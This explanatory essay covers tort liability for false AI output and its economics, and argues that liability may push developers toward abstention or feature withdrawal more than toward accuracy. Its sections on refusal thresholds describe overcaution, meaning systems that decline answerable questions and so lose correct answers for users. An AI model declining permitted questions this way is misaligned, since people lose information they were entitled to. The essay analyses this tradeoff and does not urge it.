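# Does tort liability push AI developers toward more truthful systems or toward withdrawing features?

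## What can an AI developer be sued for when its system says something false?

In a hypothetical case, someone searches online for a small roofing company, and an AI-generated summary above the usual links falsely states that a court convicted the company of defrauding homeowners. The system has confused the company with another of a similar name. Two customers read the summary and cancel their contracts, and the roofer wants the system's developer to pay for the lost work. In a similar real dispute, a Munich court barred Google from repeating AI-generated summaries that had falsely tied two publishers to scams, as Techdirt reported in July 2026.

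Tort law mostly determines whether the roofer gets any money. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States, the rules differ from state to state, and judges built most of them case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). A losing defendant pays damages, which are mainly meant to compensate the injured person for the loss, so someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house may owe the owner $3,000. Courts can also award money for pain and suffering and, for especially bad conduct, punitive damages.

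Tort law also aims to deter harm. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, expects this to push AI developers toward safer designs. Eugene Volokh, also a law professor, accepts that liability can work this way. But in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh predicts that companies will err on the side of limiting what their systems generate, at least about named people, and that users will lose accurate information along with the false. Which effect is stronger depends partly on which claims a plaintiff (the person suing) can bring.

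### Negligence and defective products

Negligence law holds defendants liable only if they took less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury that the law recognizes. A false AI statement fits if the developer skipped a check that a reasonable developer would have made and somebody was harmed by relying on the answer. A Florida pastor is making roughly this kind of claim against OpenAI, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led to a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

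The roofer would have a harder time. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are generally reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses such as lost revenue. The roofer can show no other kind of loss.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it caused, however careful it was. If this applied to AI answers without any further condition, a developer would have to pay even for a harmful falsehood that no reasonable check could have caught. Product liability, the best-known form of strict liability, makes sellers pay only for harm from *defective* products, and the plaintiff has to prove the defect.

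For AI that condition changes a good deal. The strict rule grew up around manufacturing defects, and Sharkey gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. A falsehood from a language model is seldom like that, since the model is usually working as built. So the plaintiff has to attack the design or the warnings:

- A **design defect** means that the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous. Most US courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and some want the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design. A plaintiff could argue that the developer should have made the system check its sources before it generated medical advice.
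- **Failure to warn** means that the seller did not tell users about a risk they could not easily see. A false AI statement fits if the developer knew how often such answers were wrong and let users think them reliable.

Both tests depend on what a reasonable firm would have done, so product liability for AI is probably much less strict than the name suggests.

It is also unclear whether an AI answer is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people fell severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claims against the publisher because it considered the ideas in a book to be expression, not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. Sharkey asks whether a chatbot that misidentifies a poisonous mushroom is more like the book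 or the charts, but would prefer that courts consider mass production and the scale of the possible harm instead.

Some courts have recently accepted that software functions can be products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with a minor, the judge allowed claims about missing features such as age checks and dismissed the parts that rested on what the chatbot said. If other courts make the same distinction, a product liability claim based only on a false statement would be dismissed.

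### Defamation

The roofer's natural claim is defamation, which is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that damages a person's or firm's reputation. Falsity is easy to prove here because there was no conviction. Communication to someone else, which lawyers call publication, requires only one reader other than the roofer, so the two customers are enough. The cancelled contracts show harm. The roofer must also prove fault, and what the law requires for that depends on who the plaintiff is.

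A private person or an ordinary business can generally win by showing negligence. A public official or public figure in the United States has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court introduced this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 to protect criticism of officials.

The rule assumes that someone had a state of mind about the sentence, but nobody at the company reads an AI summary before the user does. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, think it nearly impossible to prove the required mental state at the scale of modern systems. Notice may be a way around this, because the developer can no longer plead ignorance if the roofer writes to it and the same sentence keeps appearing. More unusually, to prove intent, the activist Robby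 Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built bias into its model, citing as evidence that the chatbot itself generated this explanation. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls the theory "sensational", but a Delaware judge has let the case proceed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

The distinction between public and private plaintiffs may also affect what developers let their systems generate. A reporter knows whether a story is about a senator or a shopkeeper and can check the facts of that story. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that an AI system probably can't reliably tell a senator from a shopkeeper, so a developer that guards against negligence claims from shopkeepers may end up softening its answers about senators too.

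### The dispute over Section 230

A US developer facing any of these claims may first try to invoke Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. For example, if the search engine had only linked to a stranger's web page about the roofer's supposed conviction, the roofer could sue the stranger but not the search engine.

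Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for its own content. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, notes that the statute counts as a content provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Many courts therefore ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a borderline case. Google's automatic search snippets made it look as if a man had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. An appeals court held Google immune because Google had only trimmed spaces and changed fonts in text that others had written.

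Lawyers disagree about whether a sentence composed by a model counts as somebody else's information under Section 230. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, thinks it doesn't, according to Reason, and Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned the same way during a Supreme Court argument in 2023. The legal scholar Jess Miers argued the opposite that year, on the grounds that ChatGPT generates nothing until a user prompts it and works entirely from text that other people wrote. Two trial courts had already applied Section 230 to search engines' automatic search suggestions on similar reasoning.

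Henderson and colleagues doubt that one answer will fit all systems. The immunity probably covers a tool that only quotes its sources word for word, but probably not a model that writes freely. Tools that retrieve documents and then paraphrase them fall somewhere in between. The argument against immunity looks stronger in the roofer's case, because no source about the roofer mentions the conviction and the system supplied the damaging claim itself.

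The more a company uses its own staff and contractors to shape a model's answers, the more those answers look like the company's own speech. Henderson warns in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that current law might therefore encourage developers to take a more hands-off approach to safety.

The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that lower courts have so far reached varying conclusions. Some defendants also seem to doubt the Section 230 defense. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not raised it in a suit over its product. The defense has also become less useful for ending a case early. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms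 That Host User Speech*, expects longer and costlier lawsuits as a result, even for companies that eventually win. If a company loses the immunity, the plaintiff still has to prove the tort.

### Why models generate falsehoods, and what a developer can do

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system generates and presents as fact, and it can occur without a false source. A language model learns from text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. The likely words tend to be true when the training text covers a subject often, but when it covers the subject rarely, the model is in effect guessing from association. Henderson and colleagues report that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that their coauthor Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because Lemley writes academic articles about trade secrets.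 Version 4 did not make the mistake. False statements also read just like true ones, and sometimes include invented quotations from reputable newspapers, so readers can't tell from the writing when to be careful.

A developer that worries about paying for such sentences has five responses open to it.

1. **Invest in accuracy.** The developer can train the model better, have it look up documents before answering, or check quotations and claims against their sources. This costs money on every answer, and repeated rounds of checking keep the user waiting.
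2. **Abstain.** The system declines to answer, or answers "I don't know", instead of guessing. To do this well it needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty. In 2023 that was an unsolved problem, and training on human ratings, otherwise a useful safety technique, made the estimates worse.
3. **Hedge.** The system answers with disclaimers, qualifications or a referral to a professional. This can pay off in court: a Georgia judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings in ruling for OpenAI in a defamation case, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel recounts.
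4. **Withdraw.** The developer removes the feature or the model, or closes it to some users.
5. **Geo-restrict.** The developer blocks, delays or trims the feature in particular countries or states.

Only the first increases the number of correct answers. Suppose a hypothetical system answers 100 questions about local businesses and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Better sources and checking might bring that to 85 right and 15 wrong. If the developer instead has the system decline the 40 questions on which it is least certain, and it would have gotten 25 of those wrong, it now gives 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Anyone who counts only falsehoods will prefer the second system, with 5 against 15, but its users get fewer correct answers than they did before the change. Hedging leaves both numbers at 70 and 30 and adds a disclaimer to every answer. Withdrawal brings both numbers to zero, and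 geo-restriction can do the same in one place only.

Abstention still has value, since the roofer and the two customers would much rather have had no summary than the false one. But a system can make fewer false statements without becoming any more informative, so a falling error count does not by itself show whether the developer made the system more truthful or had it answer less.

### Lawsuits and other pressures

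Tort claims are also only one reason a developer might change a product. Injured people bring tort suits for themselves after the harm, while regulation, as Sharkey explains, mostly works beforehand, through standards that a public authority sets and enforces. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their designs, whether or not anyone has sued. Political pressure, such as a senator's angry letter, and bad publicity can do a company great harm without any legal claim.

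In practice the categories overlap. Every US state has a consumer protection statute against deceptive business practices. State attorneys general are the main enforcers, but many of the statutes also let injured consumers sue. California's attorney general called OpenAI a "public nuisance" in a November 2026 lawsuit over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old tort doctrine, but here a government is using it, rather than an injured customer seeking compensation.

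In the roofer's case, the search company could easily receive the roofer's complaint, a regulator's questions and a call from a newspaper in the same week. If it took its summaries down the following week, the timing alone would not show which of these pressures was the reason. A change in tort law would have altered only the pressure from the roofer's complaint.

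## What does the economics of accidents predict?

Economists who study accident law usually ask how a liability rule changes what people do, and leave fairness aside. They add up the benefits of a risky activity, subtract the harm and the cost of preventing harm, and prefer the rule that leaves the largest total, no matter who gets it.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) sets out the standard model. A taxi firm can reduce accidents by having its drivers take more care, for example by slowing down near crossings, or by lowering its activity level, which means carrying fewer passengers. For an AI developer, care means spending that makes each answer less likely to cause harm, such as checking sources before answering. Its activity level is how many answers, features or markets it serves. The choice between making systems more truthful and withdrawing features is therefore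 largely a choice between taking more care and reducing activity, and liability rules affect the two differently.

### Care and activity

In slightly simplified notation, a firm chooses care x and activity level z. Each unit of activity costs c(x) to produce and does harm h with probability p(x), so the expected harm per unit is p(x)h. More care raises the cost and lowers the probability. If customers get a total benefit b(z) from the activity, the net gain to society is

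W = b(z) − z[c(x) + p(x)h].

The best level of care minimizes c(x) + p(x)h, which means spending another cent on checking as long as it prevents more than a cent of expected harm. The best activity level is the one at which the value of the last unit equals its cost, including expected harm.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of care and accidents, which is also the best level for society. In a competitive market, the price rises to cover the expected compensation, so customers buy only what is worth the full cost, and the level of activity is also the best for society.

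Under negligence, a firm that takes the care the court requires pays nothing, so it normally takes that care. Some accidents happen anyway, and the victims bear those losses, so the firm's prices don't include them. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers drive carefully, but their fares are too low, so people take too many rides and taxis hit too many pedestrians. A court can partly correct this by requiring more care than would otherwise be worth its cost, which raises fares. With no liability, the firm has no reason to take care toward strangers. Shavell therefore ranks strict liability first, negligence second and no liability last for accidents to strangers. Shavell (2018) later argued in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts are wrong to reserve strict liability for unusual activities.

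In this model, withdrawing a feature can benefit society. Take a hypothetical feature that answers questions about private people's criminal records. Each answer is worth $0.06 to the user, who pays the developer that full amount. Checking an answer costs $0.02 and cuts the expected harm from $0.12 to $0.07. Under negligence, the developer checks, earns $0.04 per answer and keeps the feature, although the people described lose $0.07. Under strict liability, it would pay $0.09 in checking and expected damages to earn $0.06, so it removes the feature, and society is better off by $0.03 per answer.

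If the victims are the firm's own customers, the effect of liability depends on what they know about the risk. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know how risky each restaurant is avoid the dirty ones, so restaurants stay clean even without liability. When diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for it, so it needs a legal reason to spend the money. When diners underestimate the risk, they eat out too often under negligence. Strict liability corrects this by raising the price, at least for losses that money can compensate. Chatbot users seem closest to the diners who misjudge the risk, because they can't easily spot a false answer.

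Users can also take care, for example by looking up a source before acting on a medical answer. Shavell proved that when victims' behavior also affects the risk, no liability rule based on care and harm leads both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. To choose the right activity level, the developer and the user would each have to bear the whole loss, and they can't both do that.

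### When withdrawal is wasteful

Shavell's market model assumes that customers pay for all the good a product does. Many AI answers are free, and a developer may earn much less from them than they are worth. The difference is an uncaptured benefit, meaning value that users or the public get from a product but the firm cannot collect.

The numbers in this example are invented. A free answer earns the developer $0.08 and is worth $0.30 to society as a whole. Without checking, 2 answers in 10,000 do $1,000 of harm each, an average of $0.20 per answer. Checking costs $0.05 per answer and cuts the rate to 0.5 in 10,000, which lowers the average harm to $0.05 per answer.

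| Rule | Profit per unchecked answer | Profit per checked answer | What the developer does | Net value to society per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0.08 | $0.03 | Stays and does not check | $0.10 |
| Negligence | −$0.12 | $0.03 | Checks and stays | $0.20 |
| Strict liability | −$0.12 | −$0.02 | Leaves | $0 |

Under strict liability, the developer would earn $0.08 from an answer but pay $0.10, with $0.05 going to checking and $0.05 to the harm that checking misses. So it withdraws, and society loses an answer that would have been worth $0.20 after all costs. Strict liability now ranks last, below even immunity. In general, strict liability causes wasteful withdrawal when the full cost of a careful answer is more than the developer earns from it but less than the answer is worth to society.

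The result depends on the developer being unable to raise its price. If it could charge another $0.02 per answer, it would break even under strict liability and could keep offering the feature. A company that sells subscriptions to law firms may be able to raise its prices more easily than one that puts free summaries above search results.

Negligence does well in the table because the court can observe whether the developer checked. If every victim sues and courts mistake a checked answer for an unchecked one in more than 60% of cases, the developer loses money and leaves under negligence too. Legal fees could have the same effect, because a company has to defend each claim at great expense even if it wins, as Volokh points out in The Volokh Conspiracy. If courts made no mistakes and every harmful answer led to a lawsuit, an average defense cost of $600 would use up the $0.03 profit. Under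 negligence, the developer would withdraw an answer that earned only $0.04 even if nobody sued, because the check costs more than that.

In practice few people sue over a $1,000 loss, which also changes the strict liability row. If half the victims sued and won, and legal fees were negligible, the developer would expect to pay $0.025 per checked answer instead of $0.05. It would then keep the feature and check its answers. If fewer than a third sued, it would keep the feature but stop checking. The size of the expected bill may therefore matter as much as the liability rule. In this example, a small bill changes nothing, a moderate one leads the developer to check answers, and a large one leads it to withdraw the feature.

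### The "uneasy case" for product liability

The immunity row assumes that only the law gives a developer a reason to check. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt this for many ordinary products, because customers avoid dangerous ones. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, even though the cars may have had no mechanical fault. Safety regulators also put pressure on manufacturers.

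Polinsky and Shavell therefore count only the safety that product liability adds to what markets and regulators already produce. They found no measurable addition for the several widely sold products that researchers had studied, but the costs are large. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Firms pass their share on in higher prices, which discourages purchases. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for product liability is weak where market forces and regulation are strong, as with cars and drugs, though they don't call for immediate legal change.

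A popular chatbot is widely sold, and reporters are eager to write about its mistakes. But Polinsky and Shavell also say that customers react less when a harm is small, rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to the product. Many false answers cause harm of this kind. For example, someone who follows bad medical advice and recovers slowly may never connect the two. Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023), raises the possibility that language models will become accurate fast enough on their own to leave no market failure for the law to correct.

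The argument is weakest for people like the roofer. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a firm harms strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't punish the firm by taking their business elsewhere. A search company loses almost nothing if one angry roofer stops using it. Its other users may never learn that the summary was false, and the two customers who cancelled their contracts may even think it helped them.

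In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply to Polinsky and Shavell that the evidence against product liability is too thin for such a large conclusion. They also argue that a lawsuit lets an injured person hold a manufacturer to account, which a fall in sales does not. Data on accident rates could not settle this second point, because accountability isn't among the things Polinsky and Shavell count.

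The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) is more skeptical of the courts. A new product may be safer than the one it replaces but still bring an unfamiliar kind of risk. If courts are harder on unfamiliar risks, liability will discourage the safer product. For instance, an AI system might give better medical information than the websites people used before, but invent a drug interaction that no website mentioned. A jury would hear about the invented interaction but probably not about the people the system had helped.

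### How liability for falsehood can silence true statements

Economists have long suspected that strict liability is a poor rule for libel, which is defamation in writing. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt official can't charge for most of the good it does, because rival papers repeat the story, readers pass it on, and other officials may behave better. A publisher that pays for all the harm its mistakes cause but collects only part of the benefit of its true stories will publish too little.

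Bar-Gill and Hamdani (2003), in *Optimal Liability for Libel*, added that a publisher decides both how much to spend on checking a story and whether to print it. In an example from their 2002 working paper, a source whose tips are true 70% of the time tells a newspaper that a politician is having an affair. Printing the story earns $50,000 whether or not it is true. The newspaper can print it unchecked, drop it, or pay an investigator $10,000 or $20,000 and follow the investigator's verdict. The $10,000 investigation has a 60% chance of finding out the truth, and the $20,000 one has an 80% chance. If the investigation doesn't find out the truth, the verdict is no more reliable than the original tip.

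The newspaper's choice depends on the damages it would owe for a false story. The last two columns of the table apply Bar-Gill and Hamdani's probabilities to 1,000 such tips.

| Damages for a false story | What the newspaper does | True stories printed | False stories printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $115,741 | Prints without checking | 700 | 300 |
| $115,741 to $238,095 | Pays for the $10,000 investigation | 616 | 84 |
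| $238,095 to $357,143 | Pays for the $20,000 investigation | 658 | 42 |
| Over $357,143 | Prints nothing | 0 | 0 |

Once liability leads to checking, readers lose some true stories because investigators sometimes reject a true tip. A somewhat higher award leads to better investigation, which rejects fewer true tips and accepts fewer false ones, so readers regain some of those stories. If the award exceeds $357,143, none of the 700 true stories are published, and neither are the false ones.

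Bar-Gill and Hamdani use this to criticize the reasoning behind the actual malice rule for public figures. Relaxing liability makes newspapers less afraid to print true stories, but it also gives them less reason to check. Suppose the story would cost the politician $150,000 and would be worth $300,000 to the public if true. If damages equaled the harm, the newspaper would pay for only the cheaper investigation, even though the more expensive one would be worth its cost.

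No single measure of damages leads a newspaper to make the right decisions about both checking and publishing in every case. Where checking is effective enough to be worthwhile, Bar-Gill and Hamdani would set damages equal to the public benefit of a true story instead of the harm of a false one. The newspaper can't collect that benefit, but the risk of losing the same amount over a false story gives it an equally strong reason to check. But if a true story is worth $400,000 to the public, an award of that size would be more than enough to stop the newspaper from printing anything. Newspapers can insure against such awards. Abraham (2025), in *Free Speech, Breathing Space, and Liability Insurance*, thinks legal scholars have almost completely overlooked this protection for speech.

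### Why the remaining falsehoods may do more damage

A libel harms someone only if people believe it, and they may believe more of what they read if they know that publishers must pay damages for falsehoods. *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law* (Arbel and Mungan, 2019) gives an example with 100 restaurants, 80 good and 20 bad. On the way to each restaurant, a customer asks a former employee about it. Sixty of the former employees are honest, and the other 40 hold a grudge and want to criticize the restaurant whatever its quality.

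With hardly any defamation law, customers hear 52 bad reviews, of which 20 (38%) are true. The customers in the example will accept up to a 40% risk of a bad restaurant, so they ignore the reviews and go in. Strict defamation law deters the milder half of the resentful employees from lying, which cuts the number of false bad reviews from 32 to 16. Because a bad review is now right 55% of the time, customers stay away from every restaurant that gets one, and 16 good restaurants each lose a customer they would have kept under the weaker law.

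This outcome depends heavily on the 40% figure. Customers who would accept an 80% risk would ignore bad reviews under either law, as Arbel and Mungan acknowledge. Customers who would accept only a 30% risk would avoid all 32 wrongly criticized restaurants under the lax law, so for them the strict law halves the damage. The example shows that stricter law can hurt the people it is meant to protect, but gives no reason to think it usually does.

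Some experimental evidence supports the effect on belief. Arbel (2022), in *The Credibility Effect*, told one group of participants that people who made false accusations were likely to face a lawsuit and pay substantial damages, and told another group the opposite. The 200 participants then judged accusations in a newspaper, on television, on a blog and on social media. The first group found the accusations 19% more credible. However, Arbel had just explained the law to them, so the effect on someone reading the news at home could be much smaller. In a second experiment, participants thought worse of people who hadn't sued over an accusation against them, but only where defamation law was strictly enforced.

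Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, describe a "warming effect" in which liability makes statements more credible and can thereby raise both the quality and the quantity of speech. In the $0.08 illustration, if users valued reliable answers enough to raise the developer's earnings to $0.10, the developer could afford to stay even under strict liability. But Hemel and Porat acknowledge that a rule more favorable to plaintiffs may make the harm to victims worse.

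*Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* models the same problem formally and mostly favors moderately strict law. Speech is unreliable under lax law because people freely make baseless accusations, and under strict law because they withhold true criticism. The best level of strictness depends greatly on how well courts can tell good claims from bad ones.

### A machine that produces billions of statements

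The part of these theories about deterring liars doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the model doesn't decide to lie, so liability has to work through the developer's spending and design choices. The part about audiences applies more easily. If AI summaries become more reliable, for whatever reason, the roofer's customers have better grounds for believing a summary that falsely mentions fraud.

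Scale makes the cost of errors more predictable. The newspaper in the example risks a large loss on a single tip. A developer that gives a billion checked answers at the illustration's error rate can expect about 50,000 harmful ones and $50 million of harm, and can budget for that as a shop budgets for theft. This fits Shavell's assumption that firms care only about average losses. But 50,000 potential lawsuits would also multiply legal expenses, which the 1980 model leaves out.

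A developer can also spread part of the cost of care across its answers, because it pays for better training once and uses the result in every answer. A $100 million improvement costs one cent per answer over 10 billion answers and ten cents over one billion. Large developers may therefore respond to liability by improving accuracy in cases where small ones would withdraw features. Volokh similarly worries that legal costs an established company can absorb might keep a new competitor out of the market.

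Bar-Gill and Hamdani's model also predicts which answers a developer will check. In their model, a check is most valuable when a statement is as likely to be false as true, and becomes less valuable as the publisher grows more certain either way. With the same damages, checking an answer that is 95% likely to be true is less than a fifth as valuable as checking one that is 50% likely. As with abstention, the developer can act on this only if the system's uncertainty estimates are good.

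The argument about uncaptured benefits is harder to transfer to AI. A newspaper story about a corrupt official may benefit millions of people who never buy the paper. An AI system's answer about a restaurant's opening hours is useful to one person, who might well pay for it through a subscription. But a free answer about a dangerous drug combination may be worth thousands of dollars to the user and earn the developer a few cents. The risk of wasteful withdrawal therefore probably varies a great deal between kinds of question, even within a single product.

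In one respect, courts may find an AI developer's care easier to observe than a reporter's. A reporter's diligence on one story is hard to reconstruct, but a developer can run the same system on thousands of questions with and without a check and count the errors. The results show whether the check is worth its cost, but the roofer would still have to prove separately that it would have caught the sentence about them.

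An AI developer can lower what Shavell calls its activity level while keeping its product on the market, for example by having the system decline whenever someone asks about a private person's criminal record. Most users may never notice the change. Such a reduction is less visible than in other industries, since a taxi firm that carries fewer passengers has idle cars and a newspaper that drops a story knows which one it dropped.

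## Why can refusing to answer be cheaper than being right?

When an AI system declines a question, it gives no false answer for anyone to sue over, and the developer doesn't pay to check sources. The developer loses only what a correct answer would have earned. A developer that expects to pay for falsehoods therefore has to decide how sure the system must be before it answers.

Suppose a correct answer is worth v to the developer, a false one costs it L, and silence is worth nothing. If the system's confidence c is its probability of being right, answering is worth

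cv − (1 − c)L

on average. This is zero or more when

c ≥ L/(v + L).

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

L is the expected cost of a false answer, so it already accounts for the many people who never sue. If a correct answer earns the developer $0.08 (v) and one false answer in 1,000 leads to a $720 payout, then L is $0.72, or nine times v. The system should then answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

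### Fewer errors without more knowledge

A hypothetical system receives 100 questions. It assigns a 95% chance of being correct to 60 of its answers, 70% to another 25 and 30% to the last 15, and these estimates are accurate. In the table, v is 1.

| Cost of a false answer (L) | Confidence needed | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 79 | 21 |
| 1 | 50% | 85 | 74.5 | 10.5 |
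| 9 | 90% | 60 | 57 | 3 |

From the first row to the last, errors fall by 86%, though the system has learned nothing. Users also lose 22 of the 79 correct answers. The developer could truthfully advertise that 95% of the system's answers are correct, up from 79%.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 4,326 short factual questions. When instructed always to make its best guess, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Without that instruction, it declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Removing the instruction reduced errors by 73% and correct answers by 27%.

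A developer's threshold for answering can be too high for the public when the developer captures only part of the benefit of a correct answer. Suppose L is 9 and equals the real harm, but a correct answer is worth 5 to society and only 1 to the developer. The best threshold for society is then 9/14, or about 64%, so the system should answer the 25 middle questions. The developer declines them because its own threshold is still 90%.

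Competition pushes developers to answer more often. If each refusal costs the developer 0.5 in lost business, the confidence threshold for answering at L = 9 drops from 90% to 85%. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the loss of correct answers a "utility tax" and observe that developers are often unwilling to accept it.

### When checking is worth paying for

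Now suppose the developer can check sources for the 25 middle questions, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 95%. The table shows what those 25 questions are worth to the developer before subtracting the cost of checking.

| L | Without checking | With checking | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 23.75 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 7/3 | 0 | about 20.8 | about 20.8 |
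| 9 | 0 (declines) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 19 | 0 (declines) | 0 | 0 |

Checking turns 6.25 wrong answers into right ones. As long as the system would answer anyway, each corrected answer earns the developer 1 and saves it L in damages, so the gain from checking grows with liability. At L = 7/3 the required confidence reaches 70%, and above that the system would decline the unchecked questions. Checking then makes the questions safe enough to answer but no longer saves the developer any damages. Since 1.25 of the 25 checked answers are still wrong and each costs L, the gain shrinks as L rises and disappears at L = 19.

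If checking the 25 questions costs 15, the developer pays for it only when L is between 1.4 and 7. It lets the system guess when L is lower and has it decline to answer when L is higher. If checking costs 21, the developer never does it, whatever the value of L. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers' research spending similarly rose and then fell as liability costs grew.

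These numbers are invented, and the gain falls only if checked answers still carry some risk. If checking caught every error, the gain would climb to 25 and stay there. A check that left only 1% of answers wrong would be worth its cost of 15 until L reached 39. The better the available checks, the more liability a developer can face before refusing becomes cheaper.

### Why models guess when nobody penalizes errors

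Without liability, the usual ways of training and testing models favor guessing, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

Some errors arise during the initial training on text. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but it can't work out birthdays that way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, compares this to predicting a pet's birthday from its photo, which no algorithm could do reliably. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appears only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

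Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But developers choose between models partly by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so L in the notation above is zero. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

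The 2026 paper shows how misleading it can be to rank models only by how many questions they get right. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, so it would rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard. But o4-mini also got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. Deducting about a twelfth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

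Kalai and colleagues want the major tests to state the penalty for a mistake in each question. The instructions would be for the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points and "I don't know" loses none. In general, a confidence threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is the abstention rule with v = 1.

They think basing the penalty on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Tort damages do depend on these things, so they are a crude version of that penalty, though developers often pay them years after the answer, and only to victims who sue.

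It isn't clear that models respond properly to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Four leading models of early 2026 declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still guessed so often that they scored below a system that never answered. Moon tested twelve versions of much smaller open models and found that the prompt's wording mattered far more than the stakes. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also tested models under varying penalties, and by Moon's account their refusals hardly changed either.

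A developer could instead estimate the system's confidence separately and apply the threshold outside the model. That only helps if the estimate is good.

### What the system has to know about itself

Confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose the system with 100 questions is wrongly 95% confident about the 25 middle ones. At L = 9 it answers 85 questions and gets 10.5 of them wrong, so it scores 74.5 − 94.5 = −20. It would have scored 0 by declining every question and 30 by following the rule with accurate estimates.

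A confidence estimate has to be calibrated, and it also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that reports 79% confidence on all 100 questions and gets 79 right is perfectly calibrated, but it can only answer all of them or none. One measure of this separation is how often a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 50%, and Yona and colleagues report that published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 70% and 85%.

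In their simulation, when the measure is 71%, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers. At 85% the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only once the measure reaches about 95%. Real refusals can be even less selective. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, declined 56.6% of questions when given the option. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer, so for every 100 questions users got 30 correct answers instead of 64.

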